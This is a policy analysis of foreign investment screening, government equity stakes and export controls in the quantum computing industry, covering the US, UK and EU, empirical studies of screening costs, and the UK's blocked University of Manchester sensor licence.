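D-Wave disclosed in a May filing that it would issue $100 million of its shares to the department when they signed the final documents. Rigetti filed similar terms, with shares matching the full award and the money spread over three years. Ivezic (2026), in *CHIPS Act Quantum Equity*, found that D-Wave, Rigetti and Quantinuum gave the department shares worth the full $100 million at signing, while about half the money depends on reaching milestones.

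The stake in D-Wave is the easiest to examine. The department received 7,095,721 shares, about 1.9% of the company, according to *D-Wave Quantum (NASDAQ: QBTS) Shares Drop* (Prior, 2026). If the shares were valued at $100 million, the price was about $14.09 each. D-Wave closed at $16.80 on the Friday after the award, which made the stake worth about $119 million. The government either received a discount or benefited from a rise in the market price after the parties had agreed on theirs. D-Wave's existing shareholders bear the cost, since each now owns a slightly smaller part of the company.

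A 1.9% stake cannot stop a takeover if the other shareholders want to sell. The department may also sell its own shares on the open market or privately, though the number it can sell depends on how much of the award D-Wave has drawn. Within a week of the award, D-Wave took the routine step of registering the shares for possible resale, but it does not know whether the department plans to sell any. Both D-Wave and Rigetti describe the purpose of the government's stake as improving the return to American taxpayers, and the government evidently did not design it to block a takeover.

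If a foreign company tried to buy D-Wave, CFIUS would be a far bigger obstacle than the department's votes. The award probably does more than the shares to keep work in the United States, because it pays for laboratories, equipment and purchases from American suppliers. It may also let a company put off selling itself for several years.

Public ownership creates conflicts of interest too. The Department of Commerce sets the export-control thresholds for quantum computers and is a member of CFIUS. Its decisions in both roles affect the sales, foreign investors and competitors of companies in which it now owns shares. If a Japanese fund wanted to back a rival of Rigetti, officials might assess the investment fairly, but the rival would have reason to doubt that they had.

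D-Wave also shows how hard it can be to decide where "home" is. The company began in Canada, and its May filing listed its research centre in Burnaby, British Columbia, and a planned centre in Boca Raton, Florida, among the sites that the American money would support. A Canadian official who wanted to keep quantum capability at home whoever the owner was might see the American stake as a foreign government's influence over a Canadian laboratory, but might also welcome the money, at least while some of it reached Burnaby.

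#### Europe's proposed fund

The European Commission proposed its own form of public ownership on 25 November 2026, when it announced the Sovereign Tech Equity Fund with the Quantum Act. The fund would buy shares in companies whose technology is essential to the EU's "technological sovereignty and economic security", and provide them with similar kinds of finance. The Commission plans to set it up with the member states and the European Investment Bank Group, the EU's public lender, according to EUbusiness' *EU proposes sovereign tech equity fund in boost for quantum research* (2026).

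The fund is meant for a different problem from the one Britain faced with IonQ. Large sums are so scarce in Europe that a founder may accept a foreign offer because nobody at home has made one. A European fund could make an offer, but to prevent a later sale it would also need a veto or enough votes to block one, and the announcement provides for neither. Insisting on a veto might put off the private investors whose money the company also needs, because they could no longer be sure of selling to the highest bidder.

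The Quantum Act does not appear to limit who may own a European quantum company. EUbusiness describes better access to finance, shared research facilities, monitoring of supply chains and "targeted procurement safeguards", but mentions no cap on foreign shareholdings. Stanciuc reads the proposal as instead excluding companies under non-EU control from public quantum contracts.

That could discourage a takeover almost as effectively as an ownership limit. If a German company earned 40% of its income from public contracts, an American buyer might lose those contracts as soon as the sale went through, so it would offer less or look elsewhere. But if the sale happened anyway, the rule would have the wrong effect, because the company would have fewer European customers and less reason to keep its laboratory in Germany. Britain did nearly the opposite in the Oxford cases, accepting the American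 owners and tying their companies more closely to government programmes.

### Can conditions hold people or knowledge?

A final order binds companies but does not stop their engineers from resigning. Oxford Ionics must have suitably qualified people in the UK, but they need not be the people who were there in 2025. If six senior designers left for California and IonQ hired six competent replacements, it would probably meet the condition. Even so, Britain might lose capability, because the people who leave may be the only ones who remember why an earlier design failed.

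Knowledge is even harder to keep at home because IonQ can copy it without removing it from Oxford. IonQ announced that it would build Oxford Ionics' chip technology into its own systems, and neither published condition prevents this. In a few years, the company may have a second team in the United States that understands the technology just as well. Export controls may require licences for some transfers, but the commercial purpose of the purchase was to combine the two companies' work.

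Supporters of the British approach can fairly reply that the country did not need exclusive knowledge. If the government wants a quantum computer it can inspect and a team it can call on, a second team in Maryland does not deprive it of either. Much of the skill also lies in a group of people used to working together, which is difficult to reproduce from documents. This reply is less convincing if the aim is to stay ahead of other countries or to have something they need. Once IonQ can do the same work elsewhere, Britain loses most of that advantage, even if nobody in Oxford loses a job.

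The wording of the conditions also leaves IonQ some room. It must host future generations of "Oxford Ionics' trapped-ion quantum computing hardware" in the UK, but it is unclear whether this covers a machine that engineers in several countries designed together and IonQ sells under its own name. IonQ must also maintain functions in the UK, but there is no public figure for staff or spending. It could keep its Oxford operation at its present size, put all its growth into other sites, and still argue that it had met the requirement.

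Ownership also matters less if a company depends on others for important parts. According to IonQ's advertisement for a software director, an outside chip factory makes the devices that control the ions, but IonQ did not name the factory. If it is abroad, Britain's access to new machines depends on a foreign supplier whoever owns Oxford Ionics, and an order about the company's British sites can do little to change that.

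### Who checks that the owner complies?

Breaking a final order is an offence under the NSI Act, but the government can act on a breach only if someone detects it. Some British orders include ways to check compliance. Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* lists cases in which the government put an observer on a subsidiary's board, required a committee to oversee sensitive work, or made companies submit reports and security audits. The published notices for Oxford Ionics and Oxford Nanoscience mention none of these measures, but the notices are summaries, and the full orders may contain unpublished reporting duties.

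The government has some practical ways to find out whether the conditions are being met. If Nanoscience failed to deliver a refrigerator, the laboratory waiting for it would complain. If IonQ stopped bringing its newest machines to Oxford, an assessor who asked to test one would find out. Both conditions are easiest to enforce when the government is an active customer, and it may learn very little if it places no orders.

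A gradual decline is harder to detect. The buyer breaks no condition when one engineer leaves or a new project begins in Maryland instead of Oxford, but after five years the British site might be mostly servicing machines designed elsewhere. A useful check would be to compare the number of senior designers, research spending and new patents with the levels at the time of the sale. The government could do this privately, but it has published no such figures, so outsiders have to rely on job advertisements.

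Conditions can also last too long. If another kind of quantum computer proves better than the trapped-ion kind, IonQ might sensibly want to close the work that the order protects. The minister can change or revoke an order, and British law requires him to keep each one under review. Neither notice includes an end date or a date for reconsideration. Adding one would give companies more certainty.

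### Do conditions lower the price founders receive?

Requiring buyers to keep laboratories in Britain should, in principle, lower the prices they will pay for companies. Suppose Larkfield, a British quantum company, is worth £100 million independently. A buyer that could close its laboratory and move the work to its own might save enough to pay £130 million. If the government requires the laboratory to stay, the buyer has little reason to pay the extra £30 million, and Larkfield's founders and investors lose it. Investors who expect this may put less money into the next British company, or ask its founders to set it up abroad.

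CMS warns that conditions can be "long-lasting and burdensome" and can affect the commercial reason for a deal. The Oxford cases do not show how large this effect is. IonQ agreed its price three months before the order, and Harme still described the deal as worth about $1 billion after it closed. IonQ's advisers may have expected such conditions and allowed for them in the offer. IonQ may also have wanted to keep the Oxford team anyway, in which case the conditions would have cost it almost nothing.

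City AM's *Oxford Instruments shares sink as it sells quantum business to US firm* reported that Nanoscience sold for barely more than one year's revenue. The £60 million price seems low for a quantum company by that measure, but it was also about sixty times Nanoscience's adjusted operating profit. Low profits explain the price at least as well as fear of screening does, and one sale with no rival bid for comparison is not enough evidence to distinguish the two explanations.

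Supporters add that taxpayers have also helped pay for these companies. The British government has announced £670 million for quantum computing, and public money has long supported the universities where many of the founders and engineers trained. Supporters therefore think taxpayers can reasonably ask that some of the work stay in the country. Founders could answer that they never agreed to repay research funding by accepting less for their shares. A government could settle much of this disagreement by paying for what it wants, for example with a long contract to use the laboratory. The Nanoscience order partly does this, because it requires the company to supply the government only on reasonable commercial terms.

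### What if every ally did the same?

IonQ can manage one British order, but it also has operations in Canada, Italy, South Korea, Sweden and Switzerland, and each of those governments could make the same demand. If they all did, IonQ would have to keep a research team, equipment and perhaps some manufacturing in every country, even where the teams did similar work. In a bad year it could make cuts only in the United States, and the US government might object. An American company with fewer obligations, or a Chinese one that did all its work in one place, could spend the same money on a single stronger team.

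Few countries have enough quantum companies to manage alone, especially since most of these companies do not build computers. A country that kept all its companies in domestic hands might end up with several that were too small to develop a large machine. Public funding could make this worse if each government paid its own preferred company to solve the same engineering problem.

Supply guarantees raise a similar difficulty. Britain now has a promise of refrigerators for its government projects. If Finland obtained the same promise from Bluefors, it would make little difference while there were enough refrigerators for everyone. In a shortage, each country's government projects would come first. An American or Dutch laboratory that depended on both suppliers would have to wait behind both governments, and British laboratories that use Finnish equipment would be delayed by the same kind of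 rule that Britain introduced.

The British orders did not keep the companies small. IonQ and Oxford Ionics merged, and Quantum Design added Nanoscience's refrigerators to its own range of instruments. Conditions that protect one important site let a company grow across borders, which a ban on foreign ownership would not. Such conditions do the least harm when each country protects what it is unusually good at. If six countries each insisted on a complete quantum computer industry, they would get much less from the same money.

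Allies could also promise one another access to equipment. For instance, Britain might guarantee refrigerators to Canadian government projects in return for access to a Canadian machine. The Commission wants the EU to work with international partners on supply chains, and the EU Screening Regulation will give member states a formal way to comment on one another's cases. Neither would oblige a country to share scarce equipment. The published conditions on Oxford Nanoscience cover only the UK government's projects and programmes.

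## The case for letting allied capital in, and what screening costs

Many founders and investors think governments worry too much about buyers from friendly countries and too little about whether quantum companies can raise enough money. They generally accept that officials should examine investors tied to rival states. But they want a Japanese company or an American venture fund to face a quick, predictable review, or none, because a company that runs out of money cannot keep its laboratory open.

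Some security analysts reach a similar conclusion by looking at the supply chain. Quantum computers need parts from several countries, and these analysts want allies to support one another's suppliers so that those suppliers don't shrink or turn to China.

### Years of spending before much revenue

Suppose Larkfield spends £6 million a year on its forty employees, equipment and rent. Its customers are laboratories that buy a few control systems at a time. To make control systems for much larger quantum computers, it has to redesign its circuits and build a factory before anyone orders in bulk. A bank will not lend much against designs that may not work, so Larkfield has to sell shares, probably several times.

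Vidal Bustamante and Burke (2026), in *Quantum's Industrial Moment*, describe how this can trap a whole industry. Demand for quantum machines is too small and scattered to justify much private investment in specialised parts, so the parts stay expensive and slow to arrive, which holds back demand for the machines. They cite a forecast that the world market for quantum computers and sensors will be about $3 billion in 2027. By QED-C's count, venture investors put more than that into quantum firms in 2025 alone, so the industry depends heavily on investors willing to wait for a return.

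A company that cannot find patient investors at home may accept money from almost anyone. *Should Governments Restrict Foreign Investments in Startups?* (Paine, Townsend and Xu, 2025) describes the case of Kateeva, which MIT-trained scientists founded in 2008 to make printers for a new kind of display screen. American venture funds backed it early on but were moving towards software and had less interest in paying for factories. In 2016 Kateeva raised $88 million in a round led mainly by Chinese investors, including two large display manufacturers. Its plans to list in the United States stalled, Chinese investors gained more control in 2019, and its founders and senior engineers began to leave.

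Supporters of exclusion can fairly cite Kateeva as a warning about Chinese money, but supporters of allied capital can reply that a ban would have left the company with the same factory to pay for. There is no evidence on whether a Japanese or European investor would have funded the company, but making it easier for them to invest would at least have given the founders another choice.

### Where the money is

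European quantum companies fall furthest behind American ones in later funding rounds and on public markets, as Dugo and Sisto found. The valuations of private companies show a similar gap. Seskir and colleagues found eight private quantum companies whose reported value exceeded $500 million at their latest funding round:

| Home | Companies | Combined value, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| United States | PsiQuantum, SandboxAQ, QuEra | 13.5–13.8 |
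| China | Origin Quantum, TuringQ | more than 4.2 |
| Canada | Photonic | 2.0 |
| Israel | Quantum Machines | 0.7 |
| EU | Multiverse Computing | more than 0.5 |

These figures are valuations, not amounts raised, and they come from funding rounds between February 2025 and June 2026. SandboxAQ also does substantial AI work. Even so, only one company on this list is from the EU, which has more quantum companies than the United States. Among publicly traded companies, IonQ was worth about $13.4 billion in October 2026, more than four times as much as IQM and Pasqal combined.

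IQM, a Finnish company that builds quantum computers from superconducting circuits, has gone abroad for both venture capital and a stock market listing. Ten Eleven Ventures, an American firm, led its $320 million funding round in September 2025, and the Finnish state investor Tesi also took part. IQM has since listed its shares in North America, with an additional listing in Helsinki.

If Finland had turned American investors away, IQM would probably have raised less or taken longer, because few European funds could have led a round this large. But IQM may have had some alternatives. Tesi's involvement shows that some money was available in Finland, and a company may prefer an American investor for its contacts even if it could raise the money elsewhere.

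Screening also treats the two steps differently. The lead investor in a large round usually wants a board seat, so from 2028 a deal like IQM's would probably need approval under the EU Screening Regulation. Buying a few IQM shares on an exchange would not. Strict screening could therefore push companies to list earlier. That has its own risks, since all six companies in the comparison by Seskir and colleagues that began trading in 2026 had fallen below their first-day value by mid-October.

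### Parts from several countries

Even the United States, which has the most funding for quantum technology, cannot build every kind of quantum computer from domestic parts. Vidal Bustamante and Burke of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found three weak points in the supply chain. Computers that use atoms, ions or light need very stable lasers and optics, which only a few firms in various countries make, mostly for laboratory use. Superconducting computers need dilution refrigerators, which also come from few makers and use helium-3, a scarce and tightly regulated gas. Some specialised materials come largely from China, including thin films of lithium niobate, a crystal used to control light on a chip.

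Less than 12% of American federal quantum funding since 2018 has gone to supporting technologies and manufacturing. Some suppliers have merged or moved into larger markets and dropped their quantum products. Vidal Bustamante and Burke recommend agreements with allies to secure parts while the United States builds up its own production. They also criticise both Europe's push for technological sovereignty and broad American tariffs, which could cut companies off from parts and customers.

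This is a stronger argument for trade than for foreign ownership. An American company can buy a German laser without owning any of the firm that makes it. Investment matters when the supplier cannot fund an expansion from its existing orders. Suppose the laser maker could build a second production line if an American customer bought 15% of its shares. If officials took nine months to approve the purchase, the laser maker might lose the customer or spend those months making lasers for someone else.

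### Measures for trusted investors

Governments have three main ways to make screening easier for investors they trust. They can exempt investors from certain countries, learn about frequent investors in advance, or stop reviewing the kinds of deals that rarely cause trouble.

#### Excepted states

Only four countries have the excepted status that spares their qualifying investors a CFIUS review of minority stakes, so funds from allies such as Finland, Germany and Japan don't get this exemption. To keep the status, a country must have an effective screening system of its own and cooperate with the United States on investment security. Screening more investment at home can therefore help an ally's companies invest in America. The requirement makes sense if Washington fears that a rival will buy a British company to reach its American subsidiary.

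#### The Known Investor Program

The Treasury announced the Known Investor Program in May 2025 to carry out the president's promise of a fast track for allies. Investors would give CFIUS information about their owners, managers, past compliance and strategy before they had a deal to report, and could then submit a shorter filing when they had one. CFIUS has been testing the idea with some of its most frequent filers, who fill in a longer questionnaire than usual.

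In February 2026 the Treasury published draft conditions for joining. CSIS's *Foreign Investment Attraction and CFIUS*, an analysis by another Washington think tank, summarises them:

- the investor files often, for example with at least three cleared deals in the past three years and another expected within twelve months;
- it has a clean record with CFIUS, for example with no finding in the past five years that it misstated or left out information;
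- it has limited ties to adversary countries, for example with no more than a 10% interest from one and no right for it to appoint directors.

Cleary Trade Watch's *Treasury Seeks Public Input on CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026) points out that the conditions do not formally limit the programme to particular countries. A fund from Singapore could qualify, and a British fund could be excluded because of its partners. These conditions are more precise than a list of friendly countries, because investors from allied countries may have owners elsewhere. In one case CSIS mentions, a German pharmaceutical company wanted to buy another German company with operations in the United States, and CFIUS flagged the deal because a Chinese investment firm owned the buyer.

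The first condition would exclude many of the investors that quantum start-ups need. If Orsino made one American investment every two years, it could never get three clearances in three years. A sovereign wealth fund or a large industrial group could do so easily. Gibson Dunn (2026) likewise expects that only the most active filers may benefit.

Investors who qualify may not save much time on a quantum deal. The programme would help CFIUS assess the threat from the investor, but officials would still have to assess what the American company has that an adversary could exploit. For a maker of quantum chips, the second assessment may well be harder. Some investors told the Treasury that they might have to disclose a lot for a small gain. They asked for lower filing costs or a presumption that their later deals carry less risk, but the draft promises no particular outcome. Others wanted stricter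 checks on members.

The programme has also moved slowly. CSIS expected final details by the end of 2026, but Fitzgerald (2026), in *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says*, reported in September that the launch would come in 2027.

#### Low-risk deals in Britain

In July 2025 the British government proposed to stop requiring notification of some internal reorganisations and of the appointment of liquidators and special administrators. If a group moves a quantum subsidiary from one of its holding companies to another, the same people still own it, so a security review rarely achieves much. The change would reduce paperwork, but it would not help a foreign investor buying into a British quantum company for the first time.

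The government's wider changes to the NSI Act were on hold in July. *Under Burnham, Investment Screening Remains Hard to Predict*, a September commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, describes a conflict in the policy between protecting strategic interests and attracting investment. An American fund considering a British quantum firm therefore cannot be sure which aim the government will put first when the fund wants to sell.

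| Measure | Who benefits | What changes for them | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excepted states | Qualifying investors from four countries | No CFIUS review of minority stakes | In force |
| Known Investor Program | Frequent filers with clean records and few adversary ties | Shorter filings, but the same legal test | Pilot, with launch expected in 2027 |
| British exemptions | Mainly groups reorganising their own companies | No notification | Proposed |

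### What happens to investment after screening begins

Researchers usually estimate the effect of screening by comparing covered and uncovered industries before and after the rules change. If foreign deals fall by 10% in uncovered industries and by 25% in covered ones, researchers attribute the 15-percentage-point difference to screening. This method, called difference-in-differences, works only if deals in the two groups would have followed similar trends without the rule change.

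#### Takeovers and minority stakes

Foreign takeovers of American companies in sensitive industries became rarer after Congress strengthened CFIUS in 2007. The evidence covers listed companies from 1990 to 2016 and foreign purchases of more than half a company for at least $100 million. In 61 industries that CFIUS considered important to national security, the yearly chance of such a takeover fell by about half a percentage point compared with other industries. That is a large drop, since the average yearly chance in the sample was 2.1%. The drop was largest among companies with many patents.

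The main difficulty is that the detailed rules became final in November 2008, during the financial crisis, when foreign buyers may have had other reasons to avoid technology companies. But American takeovers of the same companies did not fall, so a general loss of interest in these industries is unlikely to explain the change. Foreign purchases worth less than $100 million did not fall, so the result is a poor guide to quantum start-ups, which mostly sell small stakes. It also predates the 2018 reform that brought such stakes under review.

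Eichenauer and Wang (2024), in *Mild Deglobalization*, studied a much wider set of deals. They recorded when 43 EU and OECD countries began to screen each industry and counted cross-border mergers and acquisitions between 2007 and 2022, including purchases of minority stakes. They compared each newly screened industry with other industries in the same country and with the same industry abroad. Screening reduced the number of deals by 11.7–16.0%, or about 20 to 27 deals per country.

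The fall in deals came from minority stakes, while purchases of at least half a company increased. Eichenauer and Wang think the cost and uncertainty of a review are a greater burden on small deals. A £200,000 legal bill is minor in a £500 million takeover but a serious expense in a £3 million investment, which is bad for quantum start-ups. Deals by both American and Chinese investors fell, but deals within Europe, most of which are exempt from screening, did not.

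The effect appeared immediately and faded after two years, perhaps because investors and their lawyers learned how the rules worked. The missing deals did not return later, so some investors seem to have given up or gone elsewhere. If they went to another country in the sample, the comparison would overstate the total loss, because the deals missing from one country would be added to another's count. A government may also begin screening an industry because foreign interest in it has changed. Eichenauer and Wang found no sign that investment trends in the industries already differed before screening began, but they could not rule out every such cause.

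However, Eichenauer and Wang cite a study by Albori and colleagues of 17 OECD countries from 2012 to 2018, which found no fall in the amount of foreign equity investment. Both results could be right. If screening mainly discourages small deals, the number of deals can fall noticeably while the total amount invested hardly changes. Many start-ups could then lose an investor with little effect on a country's investment statistics.

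#### Innovation and venture funding

Screening can affect a company that has no foreign investors. Venture funds make most of their money when they sell a company or list it. If screening keeps out foreign buyers, American investors may expect a lower sale price in ten years and pay less for the shares today.

He, Huang and Jia (2025), in *Shielding or Stifling?*, looked for this effect in patents. They collected news of foreign acquisitions that CFIUS had stopped between 2008 and 2017, including deals the parties abandoned under pressure. They compared American start-ups in the affected industries with start-ups elsewhere. After the first such case in an industry, its start-ups produced about 18% fewer patents, and the fall lasted around three years. In the fields where a company had concentrated its work, the fall was about 26%.

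The start-ups also moved into fields they knew less well, and the quality of their patents there, measured by citations from later patents, did not immediately improve. If a blocked sale in quantum computing had the same effect, a company good at qubit control might spend its next few years learning to make something less sensitive.

The estimate depends on each blocked deal being a surprise, unrelated to other changes in the industry. He and colleagues argue that CFIUS's secrecy makes this plausible. But CFIUS is more likely to stop deals in technologies that are attracting new foreign interest or military attention, and those technologies may also be changing in other ways. Patents are also an imperfect measure of invention, because a start-up that has just learned its technology is sensitive might keep more of its work secret.

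Paine and colleagues review the evidence on venture funding since FIRRMA and conclude that restrictions have reduced the capital available to start-ups and disrupted investor networks, affecting American funds as well as foreign ones. Venture funds usually invest in groups, so the loss of one member can affect the rest. If a funding round needs $50 million and a Korean company withdraws its $15 million, the American funds must find a replacement, accept a smaller round or drop out themselves. The Korean company may also have brought a customer or a factory that another fund could not offer.

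FIRRMA's effect is hard to isolate because the law took full effect just before the pandemic, when relations between the United States and China were already deteriorating. Quantum funding has since reached record levels. It might have grown even faster without screening, but American quantum firms as a group have not lacked funding.

### Why few blocked deals do not mean a low cost

Officials often defend screening by pointing out how few deals it stops. The Cabinet Office's *Investment screening powers protect national security and support growth* (2026) reported that the British government had cleared 95.6% of the notifications it reviewed without further action. That figure is fair evidence that ministers do not routinely block deals, but it does not measure most of the ways screening can discourage investment.

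In a hypothetical country with no screening, a hundred foreign investors want to put money into quantum companies. When the government introduces a review, twenty decide it is not worth the trouble and five invest in another country. The other 75 file, but ten of them first give up a board seat or access to technical information. Three withdraw during the review, and officials block one. The official block rate is one in 75, or 1.3%, but 29 of the hundred investments have been lost and up to ten more have changed.

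Governments publish figures for only part of this process. CFIUS reports how many parties withdraw and abandon their deals. A&O Shearman's *Navigating the evolving U.S. national security investment landscape* (2026) mentions four deals in 2024 that collapsed after CFIUS said it could not fully deal with the risks. Changes to a deal are harder to count because lawyers can make them before anyone files, and there is no record of investors who never make an offer. Eichensehr and Hwang (2023), in *National Security Creep in Corporate Transactions*, found that the expansion of security reviews had caused parties to renegotiate or abandon numerous deals.

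Delay costs a company money even when officials approve a deal unchanged. Some lawyers advise companies to allow five or six months for a CFIUS review, from filing to completion, according to CSIS. At £6 million a year, Larkfield would spend up to £3 million while it waited. It might have to borrow, postpone hiring or accept a lower price from an investor who knew it was short of money. A large company could afford the wait much more easily.

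Uncertainty about the rules adds to the expense of screening. In 2019 the main American venture capital association asked CFIUS to clarify or adjust 11 parts of FIRRMA, according to Axios' *Venture capital industry wants more clarity on foreign investment rules* (2019). Clearer rules would let harmless investors avoid some of the expense, but they could also show hostile investors how to stay just outside CFIUS's jurisdiction.

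### When a missing deal is no loss

Screening is meant to stop some deals, so a fall in foreign investment is not necessarily a loss. Whether the policy worked in the example depends on who the 29 missing investors were, which the count alone does not show. The policy was a success if they were mostly working for a hostile army, but an expensive failure if they were mostly Japanese and Canadian companies put off by the paperwork.

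Eichenauer and Wang acknowledge that their estimate includes deals that governments prohibited, dangerous deals that the rules deterred and harmless deals that the expense discouraged, and that they cannot separate the three. They think the fall is probably too large to consist only of deals that governments wanted to stop. The drop in American investment supports this view if one regards American investors as safe, but people who want to keep quantum capability at home would be less troubled by it.

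The American evidence is mixed as well. *National Security Policies and Corporate Investment*, an analysis of deals that CFIUS stopped, found that 92% involved Chinese buyers, mostly of technology companies. CFIUS therefore seems to have concentrated on the investors it considered dangerous. But foreign takeovers in the same industries then fell, and American buyers did not make up the difference. Some of the buyers who stayed away may also have been Chinese, but if others came from allied countries, CFIUS had discouraged investment it probably would have approved.

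Some foreign investment may do more harm than good even when it pays for useful research. *Fencing off Silicon Valley* (Akcigit, Ates and colleagues, 2020) models two competing countries in which start-ups can take money from a foreign company. The start-up can pursue an idea that nobody at home would fund, while the foreign company gains knowledge that helps it catch up. In the model, the leading country can sometimes benefit from making such investments more expensive, even though some of its start-ups then go without funding. Whether it benefits depends on how much the investor learns that it would not have learned anyway.

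The harm from screening also depends on how easily a company can replace the lost investment. An American quantum firm that loses a Chinese investor can look for another in the world's largest venture market, while a Finnish firm that lost its American investors would have far fewer alternatives. The same rule could therefore hurt Europe much more than the United States, and American studies may understate the harm elsewhere.

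Researchers could use the American export controls of September 2024 to measure some of these costs for quantum firms directly. A company whose computer is just above the controls' threshold may have to file with CFIUS before a foreign investor takes a small stake, while a similar company just below it may not. Researchers could compare how much foreign money each group raises, from which countries, and what rights the investors receive. There may be too few companies near the threshold for a precise answer, and those below it may expect to cross it soon. But if Japanese and European investors avoided only the companies above the threshold while Chinese investors avoided both groups, that would be good evidence that the filing rule was mainly discouraging allies.

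## The case for open research and international collaboration

Quantum companies need foreign scientists as well as foreign money. Many grew out of university laboratories, where people from several countries work together and publish most of what they find. Scientists and universities who defend this system rarely object when a government stops a hostile buyer from taking over a company. But they worry that rules written for takeovers also apply to laboratories, where they can delay a licence or a joint research centre, and that other security rules make it harder to hire people and win grants.

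### What research gains from openness

A physicist who publishes a way to reduce errors in a quantum computer gives competitors the idea. In return, groups in other countries test the method, find its faults and publish improvements that the physicist can use. A country that kept such work secret would have to find the faults by itself. It would also struggle to recruit young scientists, who need publications to get their next job.

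The Bureau of Industry and Security accepted much of this argument when it wrote the American export controls of September 2024, even though its job is to restrict exports. It described quantum computing as a global effort in which researchers borrow and improve ideas from around the world, and it expected those who absorb new developments quickly to have a major advantage. It also reported a worldwide shortage of experts. More than half of American degrees related to quantum information science go to temporary residents, and the Bureau concluded that the country would continue to rely on foreign talent.

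Researchers need access to equipment as well as ideas. *Navigating the Quantum Divide(s)* (Gercek and Seskir, 2024) gives the example of scanners that map brain activity by measuring its magnetic field. Only about 200 conventional models were in use worldwide in 2022, and they are about as bulky as MRI scanners. Quantum sensors allow the same instrument to fit into a helmet, so scientists can study people who are walking or playing table tennis. The groups that already have the old scanners will probably get the new ones first, which will let them study questions that others cannot. Export licences could widen this gap if they delayed sales to laboratories in poorer countries.

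Scientists in smaller countries have particular reason to worry. In *Quantum Diplomacy within the Southeast Asia Quantum Ecosystem*, Choong, Mohd Shah and Yap (2025) accept that governments see export controls as necessary, but argue that the controls deepen divisions between countries. Malaysia, where they work, has five quantum start-ups. Most of its neighbours cannot afford to develop quantum computing, communication and sensing at the same time, so Choong and colleagues want each country to build on what it already does well and share the results. Scientists from Malaysia, Thailand, the Philippines, Indonesia and Singapore met in April 2024 and set up a regional network to begin this work.

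Some researchers object to any military involvement in their work, even by their own government. In a manifesto of January 2026, Quantum Scientists for Disarmament reject military uses of their research and argue that universities must stay neutral if public science is to serve everyone. They want a public database of all military-funded projects at public universities. This would help foreign scientists decide whether to join a project, but it would also help foreign intelligence services identify targets. Most universities are less radical, accepting defence money and mainly wanting fewer obstacles to working with foreigners.

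### Where the law draws the line

American export controls do not apply to published information or to know-how from fundamental research. The rules define fundamental research as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. The researchers must also have accepted no restrictions for reasons of secrecy or national security. A university group that develops a better qubit and intends to publish the design can therefore discuss it with a colleague in Beijing.

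The exclusion covers what the group discovers, but not everything it uses. If Larkfield lends the group confidential circuit designs, they remain controlled. The group also needs a licence to ship a listed refrigerator abroad, even for an experiment it will publish in full. A sponsor may check a draft paper for its own trade secrets, but if it can stop the group from publishing the results, the research no longer counts as fundamental.

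British law has a narrower exclusion. Under the UK government's *National Security and Investment Act guidance on notifiable acquisitions*, a buyer is unlikely to have to notify the purchase of an organisation "undertaking solely fundamental research into quantum information science". Most companies do not meet the "solely" condition, because even early design work counts as development. A bank whose staff were developing an algorithm to run trades on someone else's quantum computer would be in the quantum sector.

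Even an organisation that meets the test escapes only the duty to notify, and CMS warns of a heightened risk that the government will call in quantum deals. In a university, the assets whose transfer officials can call in include patents, software, laboratory equipment and rights to inventions that nobody has made yet. The UK government's *National Security and Investment Act* guidance for universities, last updated in 2024, works through ten hypothetical cases, including these five:

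| Arrangement | Position under the NSI Act |
|---|---|
| A foreign company pays for a project, sits on its steering board and will own the results | No duty to notify, but the government can call it in |
| A foreign company pays for a doctorate and will own whatever the student invents | No duty to notify, but the government can call it in |
| A university licenses its patented technology to its own new spin-out | No duty to notify, but the government can call it in |
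| A venture fund buys 27% of a quantum spin-out | The fund must notify and wait for approval |
| A company donates money for a laboratory and receives no rights | Outside the Act |

In each case, whether the Act applies depends on whether someone gains control over an asset or a company. Funding from a British public body doesn't change this. A donor that gets no rights is outside the Act, however often its engineers visit the laboratory and talk to the scientists. A government team advises universities on risky partnerships, but it cannot force them to notify the government of one.

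The American exclusion protects an exchange of knowledge, provided the scientists intend to publish. The British exclusion exempts some buyers from filing a form, but it gives no special protection to a professor who wants to license an invention or accept a sponsor. The EU Screening Regulation will have neither exclusion.

### Rules for foreign researchers

If a company shows a controlled design to a foreign employee in the United States, American law treats this as an export to the employee's country, known as a deemed export. That country is the one where the employee most recently became a citizen or permanent resident, so an engineer who was born in China and later became Canadian counts as Canadian. Permanent residents of the United States are exempt.

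For most quantum know-how, the 2024 controls require such a licence only for people from countries on two lists of concern, which include China and Russia. The Bureau thought even this requirement would be "devastating" to progress because the field depends on employees from those countries. It therefore issued a general licence, which employers can use without applying for each person.

In return, employers must report to the Bureau every year on the people from those countries who receive controlled quantum software or technology for development or production. The report contains roughly the same information as a licence application. If one of these people leaves or loses the job, the employer must tell the Bureau within 30 days. The Bureau can require an individual licence for anyone whose access seems inconsistent with national security. An employer that fails to report or leaves out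 required information breaks the law.

A Chinese physicist could join an American quantum company and work on its most sensitive chip, as long as she was not on a list of prohibited people and her employer reported her access. Yet CFIUS might well stop a Chinese fund from sending an observer to the same company's board meetings, even though the observer would learn far less than the physicist.

The two are treated differently because the physicist brings a skill that American employers cannot easily find, works under their supervision and may settle in the country. The fund brings money, which an American company can usually get elsewhere. But if the government is chiefly worried about technical knowledge reaching China, it has left open a much wider route than the one it closed. The report also does little to stop anyone, since the Bureau might hear of the physicist's return to China a month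 after she had left.

The Bureau did not promise to keep the general licence. It asked companies how many of their staff would need licences without it, and whether they would move research to other countries. Ending the general licence would affect companies more than university groups, which can often rely on the exclusion for fundamental research.

### The University of Manchester's licence

The first deal that Britain blocked under the NSI Act was a University of Manchester licence for two vision sensors its researchers had developed, SCAMP-5 and SCAMP-7. An ordinary camera sends whole pictures to a computer for analysis. A SCAMP sensor does some of the analysis on the chip and sends out only the results, so a robot can react quickly without a powerful computer. The university's suggested uses included robots, cars, toys and surveillance, according to UKTN's *UK blocks University of Manchester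 robot vision deal with Chinese firm* (2022).

Manchester agreed to license the sensors to Beijing Infinite Vision Technology. Bray described the company in the South China Morning Post as a maker of 3D rendering technology for architectural design, displays and animation. The licence would have let the company develop, make and sell products based on the sensors.

On 20 July 2022 the business secretary, Kwasi Kwarteng, stopped the deal. According to the UK government's *Publication of notice of final order* (2022), the technology was dual-use and could help build defence or technological capabilities, and the risk would arise when it passed to the Chinese company. The published reasons do not mention the company's owners or any link to the Chinese armed forces. The minister may have had secret evidence of such a link, or he may have thought the sensors too useful to give to any Chinese manufacturer.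 A small sensor that can follow a moving object has obvious uses in a military drone.

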